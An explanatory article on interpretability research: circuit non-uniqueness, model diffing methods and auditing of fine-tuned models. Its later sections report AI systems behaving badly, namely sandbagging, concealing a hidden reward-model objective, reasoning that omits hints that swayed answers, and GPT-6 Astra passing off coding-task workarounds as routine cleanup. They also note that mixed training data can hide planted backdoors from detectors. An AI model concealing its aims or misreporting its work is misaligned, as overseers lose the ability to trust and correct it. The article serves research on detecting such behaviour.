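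Both results are right because the network needs the neuron to supply a constant, but the neuron's small variations never change the answer in this room. If a thermometer broke and the readings were 0.2 and 0.9, setting h₂ to 1 would turn a correct "different" into "same". The result of an ablation therefore also depends on the choice of inputs.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found the same disagreement in a language model. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and picked 12 neurons that mattered when set to zero. Zeroing them cut the model's margin between the answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result carried over to rephrased and new questions. But giving the 12 neurons their values from other capital questions barely changed the margin. Their activations were nearly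 the same for every question, so there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this.

### Several circuits in one network

Even after careful ablations, several explanations may still fit. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a tiny network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we set either unit to zero and keep the other, the output is still always right. So A alone, B alone, and the pair all pass the usual test of a circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the pair, which is the only complete account, and doesn't give us a way to choose between A and B.

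Another kind of experiment shows that the circuit includes both A and B. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit with B alone would output 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone in the same way. These experiments were easy to choose because we knew there were two units to test. In a large network, a redundant route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

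The earlier paper *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* showed how common such ties can be. The researchers trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network perfectly. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size.

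Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for the same thing in GPT-2, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their circuits are sets of connections, each carrying one component's output to a later component. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common. With either circuit alone, and all other connections set to zero, GPT-2 picked the right name every time. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

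Chen and colleagues conclude that language models do not have a unique mechanism for a task like this. But some of their figures suggest that the circuits have more in common than their small overlap implies. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly chance, even though more than 1,190 of the second circuit's connections remained. So the second circuit did not work independently of the first. The 11 connections found in every circuit gave over 90% accuracy by themselves, and just three of them gave 86.7%.

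Chen and colleagues did find good circuits without those three connections, but only by treating two word orders as separate tasks. In the sentence about Anna and Tom, the answer is Anna, the first name mentioned. If every sentence has that order, a circuit could succeed by always choosing the first name, which is easier than handling both orders.

The three connections also show that single ablations can be misleading. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so testing them one at a time would have made all three seem unimportant. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

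### Do different circuits do the same job?

Two diagrams of a circuit can look different because the mechanisms differ, or because the search happened to keep different parts of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart using a copying task, in which a model that has seen "A B C D" and later sees "A B C" should continue with "D". They built sequences from words in four frequency bands, plus a mixed set. For each set, they ran the search three times on fresh data in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

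In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections if they were for words of similar frequency, and 36.6% if they were for words of different frequency. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and someone comparing the circuits might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

Makou and colleagues tested that conclusion by taking connections that appeared only in circuits for one band and adding them to the core common to all bands. In the largest model, these connections improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own. In the smallest model, which was bad at the task, the figure was 81%. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. But the circuits were not fully interchangeable.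 In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern did not recur in a second task on grammar.

To check that the test could detect specialisation, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the test can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

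Makou and colleagues also found that a widely used rule for scoring circuits is too generous. When scoring a circuit, many studies keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the common core by 85 percentage points.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would write the same thing. The study covered one model, GPT-2 small, and the name task. Mahale ran the search under thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work, and converted each of the 7,561 usable results into a short statement of where the mechanism lies and how large it is. Two statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the mechanism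 in the early layers, spread over many components, and the second most common placed it in a few components in the late layers.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits at least behaved the same way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of sentences, but circuits with similar accuracy would match fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

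Much of the conflict between these studies probably comes from their different standards for what counts as a circuit. In the four larger models of Makou and colleagues, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. About a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end was 51%, where guessing would give 50%. Two circuits with accuracy near chance will not succeed on the same sentences. At the high end, accuracy was 95% and raw agreement was 92%, within the 78% to 93% that Makou and colleagues report for the same measure.

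Circuit size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, so their rare errors fell on different sentences. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the layers they pointed to, the statements still disagreed 27% of the time. Makou and colleagues kept one search method and changed the inputs, while Mahale changed the method. Mahale plans to repeat the experiment on Pythia-160m, one of the models Makou and colleagues used, which would make the two studies more directly comparable.

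For now, the most plausible reading is that each search finds one of many possible circuits. When researchers require each circuit to reproduce the behaviour well, the circuits tend to share a common core, as Chen and colleagues also found. One practical response is to run the search several times and keep only the connections that most runs select.

Yavuz's experiments on single neurons add another factor, the model's confidence. In an earlier demonstration by Goodfire, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz followed this up with smaller models and questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, here Simba. In Qwen3-1.7B, this reversed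 the model's preference in 10 of 11 cases.

Since 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz tested them all. Four neurons were enough for the *Lion King* question in that model. In three models combined, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 13 of the 15 questions where the original margin was small, but only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line after looking at some of the data, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But the pattern makes sense, because an answer close to a tie needs only a small change to flip it, and many different groups can produce that change.

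### What it costs to find the right circuit

Yavuz could test every subset because there were only 12 neurons. Mahale counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, which gives 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with 9,781 digits. Any practical method must skip nearly all of them, so it matters whether a search could find the best circuit without testing every one.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this question for multilayer perceptrons. It proves that many natural versions are intractable, including some that require only an approximate answer. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve those problems for every network in a time that stays manageable as networks grow.

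These worst-case results rule out a fast method that always works, but trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the hardest ones a mathematician can construct. A heuristic could still find a good circuit in GPT-2, although its users may be unable to confirm that no smaller one exists. More computing power alone wouldn't remove the problem of ties, since an exhaustive search might return several equally good circuits.

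Less ambitious goals are cheaper. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what is at stake with a toy network that adds up the outputs of six parts and reports whether the total is odd. From inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, the parts compute:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0
- v₆ = 0

The whole network outputs x₂ because v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} can be reduced to v₁, which works alone, by removing v₂ and v₃ together. Testing one part at a time would miss this, because removing any single part breaks the circuit. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also computes x₂, and removing anything from it breaks it, but it shares no parts with {v₁}, the smallest circuit.

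Guaranteeing that no single part can be removed takes a number of checks that grows with the square of the network's size. That would be about a billion checks for the connections in GPT-2 small. A weaker guarantee, that at least one part is indispensable, takes only about 15. Hadad and colleagues also use verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with its network, within a set tolerance, across a whole continuous range of inputs, which tests on samples can't establish. So far they have done this for standard vision models rather than language models, and each check can take a lot of computation.

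### What would make one explanation the true one

Some researchers hold that a network really does run a particular algorithm, and that the task is to discover which one. *Causal abstraction* gives this idea a precise meaning. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for the field, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internals. The procedure is roughly this:

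1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables that affect one another.
2. State which activations in the network hold each variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, copy one variable's activations from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Copying activations between inputs can distinguish the two thermometer networks that always give the same answers. The hypothesis is that the second neuron holds the amount by which the second thermometer reads higher than the first. That amount is zero both for readings of 0.5 and 0.2 and for readings of 0.2 and 0.2, so copying the neuron's activation from the second case to the first should change nothing. It changes nothing in the original network, but in the rewritten network it changes h₂ from 1.3 to 1, which raises z(different) from 0.3 to 0.6 and flips the answer to "different".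 The hypothesis is therefore false of the rewritten network.

The weak point is the step that matches the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. A sufficiently powerful matching can do the computing itself, much as a codebook written after the event can make any text contain any message. Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear matchings. That restriction is sensible if networks store their variables as directions, but researchers who rely on it are assuming part of what they set out to test. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

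A realist can accept much of this. The network with units A and B has a definite structure, and the mistake was to report one unit as the whole mechanism. Likewise, the dozens of sufficient circuits in GPT-2 might mean that the true account is larger and more redundant than any of them. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who wants to recover the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters even more to a realist.

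They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which interventions the explanation has to predict, what form it may take and how they will score its errors. If several explanations tie, they would report all of them, as a pollster reports a margin of error. They would also run the same analysis on networks with random weights. With 20 such networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers could still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, but readers would at least see the choice.

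Another response is to give up on uniqueness and judge explanations by use. This works well when the use is specific. Either unit is enough to predict the output of the network with units A and B, but removing A alone would not stop the behaviour, because B would still produce it. An explanation that is good enough for prediction can therefore be useless for control, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Méloux and colleagues add that a practical benchmark can also mislead unless researchers compare the result with a random network.

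Researchers most need an explanation to be unique when they want to know whether a mechanism has changed. Two searches of the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, using the same kind of input, produced circuits that shared less than 40% of their connections. If a team searched once before an update and once after, a difference that large would not be evidence that the update had changed anything.

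## Finding what changed between two versions of a model

Researchers can run both models on the same input and subtract one version's activations from the other's, instead of searching for a circuit before and after an update. Whatever the versions have in common cancels out, leaving only the differences to explain.

Researchers call this *model diffing*, after the "diff" tools that programmers use to review updates. In introducing its own research on the subject, Anthropic compares it to approving an update to a million-line program by reading only the 50 lines that changed.

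A list of the weights that differ between two versions of a neural network is hard to interpret, because rescaling a neuron can change its weights without changing any answer. Most diffing methods therefore compare what the two versions compute on the same text, using their activations, logits or just their answers.

Finding what changed between two versions of a model is still easier than explaining a whole model. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing used for the original training, and Kocher, West and colleagues expect it mostly to change the emphasis among behaviours the model already had (*Diff Mining*, 2026). A fine-tuned model also starts from the original's weights, so neuron 700 in one version normally corresponds to neuron 700 in the other. We can't assume this correspondence between the ten Pythia runs, because they were trained separately.

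Comparing two versions of a model requires the earlier version, or at least saved answers from it. Anyone who can send prompts to both versions can compare their answers, but some methods need the logits, and others need the weights. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both versions share, such as writing insecure code.

Diffing can be used to detect that something changed, describe the change, or judge whether it matters. A method can be good at detecting changes but useless for describing them.

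### One score for a whole layer

A simple approach is to score how similar the two versions' activations are in each layer. CKA, which researchers have also used to study whether different networks converge, works as follows:

1. Run both versions on the same inputs and record one layer's activations.
2. Subtract each neuron's average, so that only the variation between inputs remains.
3. For every pair of inputs i and j, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. This gives a similarity Kᵢⱼ in the old version and Lᵢⱼ in the new one.
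4. Compare the two sets of similarities:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The score is 1 when both versions have the same pattern of similarities, apart from scale. A low score in layer 14 would be a reason to look at that layer. But the score is a single number for everything the layer does, so it can't show which behaviour changed.

CKA can also miss a change altogether. Suppose fine-tuning alters the activations on only 10 of 10,000 inputs. Those 10 inputs appear in about 0.2% of the pairs, so the score stays close to 1 unless the alterations are very large. CKA also misses a change that adds the same list of numbers to the layer's activations for every input, because step 2 removes it and the score is exactly 1.

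### One dictionary for two models

To name a change, researchers need parts that have meanings. In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models. It uses both models' activations to compute a single strength fᵢ for each item, but each item has two directions, dᵢ for the old model and eᵢ for the new one:

x̂(old) = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

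x̂(new) = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + …

Training reduces the rebuilding errors plus a penalty, λ·Σ fᵢ(|dᵢ| + |eᵢ|), where the bars denote a direction's length. If dᵢ is close to zero length and eᵢ is much longer, the item appears to exist only in the new model. *DriftScope* (Laria, 2026) describes the items as clustering into shared, old-only and new-only groups. Reading the text that activates the new-only items should reveal what fine-tuning added.

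However, some items end up in the wrong group. Suppose both models represent cakes, but the cake item contributes 1.0 to the new model's activations and only 0.08 to the old one's. With λ = 0.2, rebuilding that 0.08 exactly adds 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.08² = 0.0064 to the error. Training therefore leaves it out, and the new model appears to have learned about cakes from scratch.

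Part of what looks like a difference between two models can also come from how researchers trained the dictionary, including the size they chose. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that items that appeared exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The same gap appeared in an artificial test with known shared and exclusive factors when the dictionary had 1,024 items for 700 factors, but it disappeared with 4,096 items for 450 factors.

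An option that takes less compute is to continue training the old model's SAE on the new model and track which latents rotate or fade. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes another approach, which OpenAI had used to study emergent misalignment. The first step was to select the latents whose activations differed most before and after the problematic fine-tuning, which reduces a huge dictionary to a shortlist. Both approaches depend on the dictionary containing a latent for whatever changed.

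### Reading the average difference

The constant shift that CKA throws away turns out to be very informative when someone has fine-tuned a model on a single subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, read it with a method they call the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL). It needs both sets of weights but no fine-tuning data:

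1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At each of the first five tokens, subtract the old model's middle-layer activations from the new model's, then average the differences over all the samples.
3. Translate the average difference into tokens, for example by treating it as the model's final activations and seeing which tokens get the highest logits.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the new model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

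One of the models they tested had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. When they added the average difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues applied ADL to 33 models with *planted behaviours*, which researchers had trained in on purpose. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, for instance about how to bake a cake, from invented documents. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the ADL results, could send five prompts to both versions of each model, and had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It identified at least the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no ADL results. Details were harder to recover. The agent with ADL scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of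 the models, against 1% for the agent without it.

The trace probably exists because every document in the fine-tuning data shares a subject. If all of them are about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by always making words about cakes more likely, whatever the text is about. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the part of three fine-tuned models' activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two got better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift was a form of overfitting, while the result for the third was unclear.

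This explanation also suggests how to remove the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 documents of false facts and added ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Part of the drop came from the models learning the false facts less well, especially one small Llama model. In the other models, most of the planted belief survived while the trace faded.

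Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Fine-tuning for a specialist field fell somewhere in between.

### Reading the logits

ADL needs access to the inside of both models, but their logits may reveal more. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use them to write text that exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. They feed both models a nearly empty opening such as "The", with none of the formatting that marks a conversation, and choose each next token using

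log p(new) + β·(log p(new) − log p(old))

With β = 1, the default, each token's score is proportional to p(new)²/p(old). Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of "cake" from 1% to 4% and left "house" at 20%. Under the fine-tuned model alone, "house" is five times as likely as "cake". The new scores are 0.04²/0.01 = 0.16 for "cake" and 0.2²/0.2 = 0.2 for "house", so "house" is now only 1.25 times as likely. To keep the text sensible, a further rule excludes tokens that are less than a tenth as likely as the top token under the fine-tuned model.

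This produced specific planted facts, such as invented vote counts and drug names. The method scored higher than ADL on 19 of 20 combinations of model and false facts, and took 17 seconds on average, compared with 48 minutes for ADL. The scoring rules favoured a method that gets the model to recite, since an answer that named only the subject could score no more than 2 out of 5. The test also used narrowly fine-tuned models from the ADL study, with no ordinary text mixed into their fine-tuning data.

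Diff Mining, published in August 2026, doesn't need the models to write anything. For each token v that could follow a context x, it takes the difference between the two logits:

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ(new, x) − ℓᵛ(old, x)

In each context, the method keeps the K tokens with the largest increases. It then reports the K tokens it kept most often across contexts.

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and K = 2. The table gives Δ in three contexts, with each context's two largest increases in bold.

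| Token | "Tomorrow it may" | "The judge entered the" | "She opened the" | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| court | 0.0 | **0.3** | 0.0 | 1 |
| door | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| cake | **0.6** | **0.5** | **0.7** | 3 |
| oven | **0.4** | 0.2 | **0.5** | 2 |

The result is "cake" and "oven", although none of the contexts is about baking. This change might never show up in the models' answers. If the old logits after "Tomorrow it may" were 8 for "rain" and 1 for "cake", the increase raises the probability of "cake" from about 0.09% to 0.15%, and both versions will almost always continue with "rain". Counting also prevents a very large increase in one context from dominating the result.

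Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 samples of text, the first 30 positions in each, and K = 100. They tested the method on models whose fine-tuning data contained anything from no ordinary text to twice as much ordinary text as planted documents. At every ratio, it found more relevant tokens than ADL and helped an AI agent make better guesses. This reduces the weakness Minder and colleagues had identified, but the planted subject still became harder to detect as the share of ordinary text rose.

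A long list of tokens can mix several changes together, so Kocher and colleagues also tried grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. In a model taught false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was mostly about baking and another mostly about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals from the headings in the training documents.

The comparison is easiest when both versions divide text into the same tokens. It can miss a behaviour that depends on a kind of text the reference text doesn't include, just as a test can miss a behaviour its questions don't cover.

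### Comparing only the answers

If two models are available only as a service, a tester may be able to compare only their answers. The obvious approach is to ask another language model to read the answers and describe the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared this approach with a more elaborate one based on SAEs. Both approaches used the two versions' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

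In the simpler approach, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a claim such as "the new version uses more tables". In the SAE approach, the researchers ran all the answers through a separate model and looked for SAE features that were active more often on one version's answers than on the other's.

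A language model then judged each claim on answers to 500 new prompts. *Frequency* was the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appeared more strongly in one version, and *accuracy* was how often the claim named that version. The two approaches did about equally well on both measures, but their descriptions differed in style. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the simpler approach reported tables, while the SAE approach reported vertical bars and hyphens, the characters used to draw them.

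Neither approach had access to the internals of the two versions being compared. The SAE was applied to a different model as it processed finished answers, so the result doesn't show that looking inside a model is pointless.

In one case, researchers had deliberately fine-tuned a Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. Both approaches found that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but neither found the assumption. Kempf and colleagues later checked the answers and found that the model had never stated the assumption, though few of the prompts gave it any reason to.

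### Comparing neurons one by one

Comparing internals can also reveal a change of mechanism that leaves every output the same. If someone replaces the original thermometer network with the rewritten one, all the logits match, so Diff Mining gives zero everywhere. But for readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the second neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1.7, so comparing neurons would reveal the change on the first input.

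In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap published work comparing language models in this way. They compared each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, by what activates it and what it adds to the residual stream. Their test models had planted backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger), emergent misalignment or subliminally learned preferences. They used the comparison to find the neurons behind each behaviour and to build audits that start from the weights.

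They concluded that fine-tuning largely reuses functions the neurons already had, which supports the expectation that it mostly changes the emphasis among existing behaviours. It also means that a description of a neuron written for the old version should often still apply to the new one. The approach depends on neurons being as readable as their defenders believe. It also depends on the two versions sharing a starting point, because neuron 700 in a model trained from scratch does not correspond to neuron 700 in the old one.

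### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can only score a method for finding what changed in a model if they already know what changed. In an *auditing game*, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group has to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which auditors had to discover a model's hidden behaviour, which was to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Developers use reward models in training to score a language model's answers. The researchers had taught the model 52 false claims about these scores, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate. They then trained the model to conceal what it had learned. Some teams succeeded, using SAEs among other techniques. Others failed, even after tens of hours of researchers' time, according to Kocher and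 colleagues.

Kocher and colleagues later ran Diff Mining on a published replication of that model, based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. In a single pass over ordinary web text, the top tokens included words related to about a third of the 52 biases. Various spellings of "AI" came first, "Kotlin" (a programming language) was fifth and "chocolate" was eighth. When they used Spanish text, the top tokens included colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

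That is a useful lead, but it is far from recovering a third of the biases in full. An auditor who saw "Chocolate" would know to ask about recipes, but would learn only from the answers that the model adds chocolate where it doesn't belong. The researchers also had the list of biases when they matched tokens to them. With 52 biases on subjects from chemistry to poetry, a few of the looser matches, such as "Tech" for a bias about technological progress, could be coincidences, though "Kotlin" is much harder to explain that way.

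*Sandbagging* means deliberately doing worse than one could. In a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors received five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests, and three were harmless decoys. The auditors had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests, and they classified only one of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate how often such audits fail, but coin flips would get 2.5 right on average on the simpler question of whether each model was sandbagging. The task is hard partly because a model that hides an ability can get the same score as one that lacks it.

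Newer benchmarks are meant to make such tests repeatable. AuditBench (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) contains several variants of each planted behaviour, some with extra training meant to make them harder to uncover. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that AI agents did better than baselines on an automated auditing benchmark when they had natural language autoencoders (NLAs).

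### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

A method's success on planted behaviours may depend on how researchers planted them, so it may be weak evidence that the method would work on a real update. Minder and colleagues raised this objection to their own results. They could easily read the traces that training left in narrowly trained models, but those traces were faint or missing after training on varied data, which is what companies use for chat models.

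Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in two models with about a billion parameters each: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. For each habit, they used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed the habit about equally often. Otherwise, a method for finding habits might look better simply because the habit it was tested on was more blatant.

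Most of the training methods added the habit to a finished model, as earlier studies had done. The most realistic one went back to a late stage of the original training and altered some of that stage's data, all of which OLMo's developers had published. For the food habit, the researchers rewrote some example answers to favour Italian dishes, so the model acquired the habit along with everything else it learned at that stage.

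This integrated training often made the habit harder to find than the usual methods did. The habit was generally much harder still to find in "students", fresh models that had picked it up by training on another model's answers. No other training method made habits consistently easier or harder to find across all the habits, models and detection tools. Two audits of the same habit could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how the models were trained, even if the models showed the habit equally often.

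The objection seems largely right about the success rates. We can infer little from ADL's 91% about how often it would identify an unwanted effect of a company's next update. Szablewski and colleagues' evidence is limited to small models and simple habits, but it is consistent with the mixing experiments, and nobody has shown comparable success on broad training.

Planted behaviours can still be realistic in one important case, where someone fine-tunes a published model on a narrow subject and passes it on. The methods above would have a good chance of exposing this unless the person took care to hide it. Adding ordinary text to the training data could defeat ADL with little effort, although Diff Mining would be harder to evade. Failures on planted behaviours are also informative, because if a method can't find a habit that researchers put there deliberately, there is little reason to trust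 it to rule out one that arose by accident.

### Deciding whether a change matters

Even when comparing answers worked, someone still had to decide what to do about the differences. Between the two Gemini versions, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, which users might notice but few would worry about. In a Qwen model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the claim that it gave harmful advice was 100% accurate but applied to only 3.4% of the prompts. Ranking differences by frequency would put the tables above the harmful advice.

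Some differences are side effects of how people made the training data. Claude Sonnet wrote the false documents in the ADL study and kept reusing an invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez. When Brzozowski and colleagues exaggerated the effects of fine-tuning, the generated texts presented her as a cake researcher, a drug regulator and a specialist in Roman concrete. She appeared in between a quarter and just over half of the training documents for four of the five subjects. For the fifth, cakes, she appeared in only 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of the generated texts. So something's prominence in a diff can be a poor guide to how common it was in the data. The name is harmless, but an auditor could use it to trace where the data came from.

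Comparing two versions' answers can also give a misleading picture of what changed. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, such as knowledge of how to attack computer systems, and then check that its score on questions about the subject has dropped. The answers alone would suggest that the knowledge is gone. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available models that had gone through this kind of training, called unlearning. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that the more general methods seemed to work much like a backdoor, with the subject itself as the trigger. Someone with the weights might therefore be able to recover the knowledge.

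## Reading a model's reasoning in words

Researchers who compare neurons or logits still have to interpret the results. Sentences would be easier to use, and two kinds of text seem to show what a language model is doing internally. One is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The other is a description of the model's activations, written by a second model trained for that task.

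### Written reasoning is also an output

A model generates its chain of thought one token at a time, just as it generates an answer. The chain of thought is therefore an output, and different mechanisms can produce the same text. But the model also uses the text it has already generated as input for the next token, so a number it writes early can become part of the calculation.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether readings of 0.9 and 0.2 differ by more than 0.5. It writes "0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is more than 0.5", and then "yes". The model may have used the written 0.7 to reach its answer. Or it may have reached "yes" before writing anything, because one number was near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom, and added a subtraction because explanations like this usually contain one. To find out, we could change the written 0.7 to 0.3 and let the model continue from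 there. If it now answers "no", it was using the number. If it still answers "yes", the answer probably didn't depend on the written number, though the model might also have detected and corrected the mistake.

Models rely more on their written reasoning for harder problems. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute before producing a token. A calculation that needs more steps has to continue through the text the model writes.

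Reasoning is faithful if it matches the steps the network actually took, but a safety team often doesn't need that much. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how well an observer can tell particular things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. If a coding model writes "the tests only check three inputs, so I'll return those three answers", a monitor can flag the cheating even if the model arrived at the idea in a way it never wrote down. Accurate reasoning can also be hard to monitor, if it describes each step so blandly that a monitor misses their combined effect.

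Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading models' reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They expected this to miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of oversight does, and warned that developers could easily lose the opportunity to monitor models this way.

### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested faithfulness by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They asked each question with and without the hint, and when the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. So in most cases the reasoning left out a hint that had apparently changed the answer.

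Counts like this need care because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model chooses A in 30 of 100 attempts without the hint and in 70 of 100 with it. The hint probably accounts for about 40 of those 70 answers, but nobody can tell which. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of the 70, the rate is 29% for all 70 answers, but it could be as high as about 50% for the answers that the hint changed.

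Later tests measure whether a second model, the monitor, can tell what the first model did by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a test suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. Some tasks insert a hint or make another controlled change, and the monitor has to say whether this affected the answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the first model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or say whether it cheated on a coding task.

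The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches 100% but clears nothing, so it scores 0.

### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A monitor given only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the overall gap came from Astra writing less, since it often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed and sometimes wrote no reasoning. On several tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long reasoning of similar length.

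The gap did not close on two tasks, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions in which the researchers had inserted a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of it. The hint experiments found the same fault in 2025. On coding tasks that could not be completed honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more often said it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

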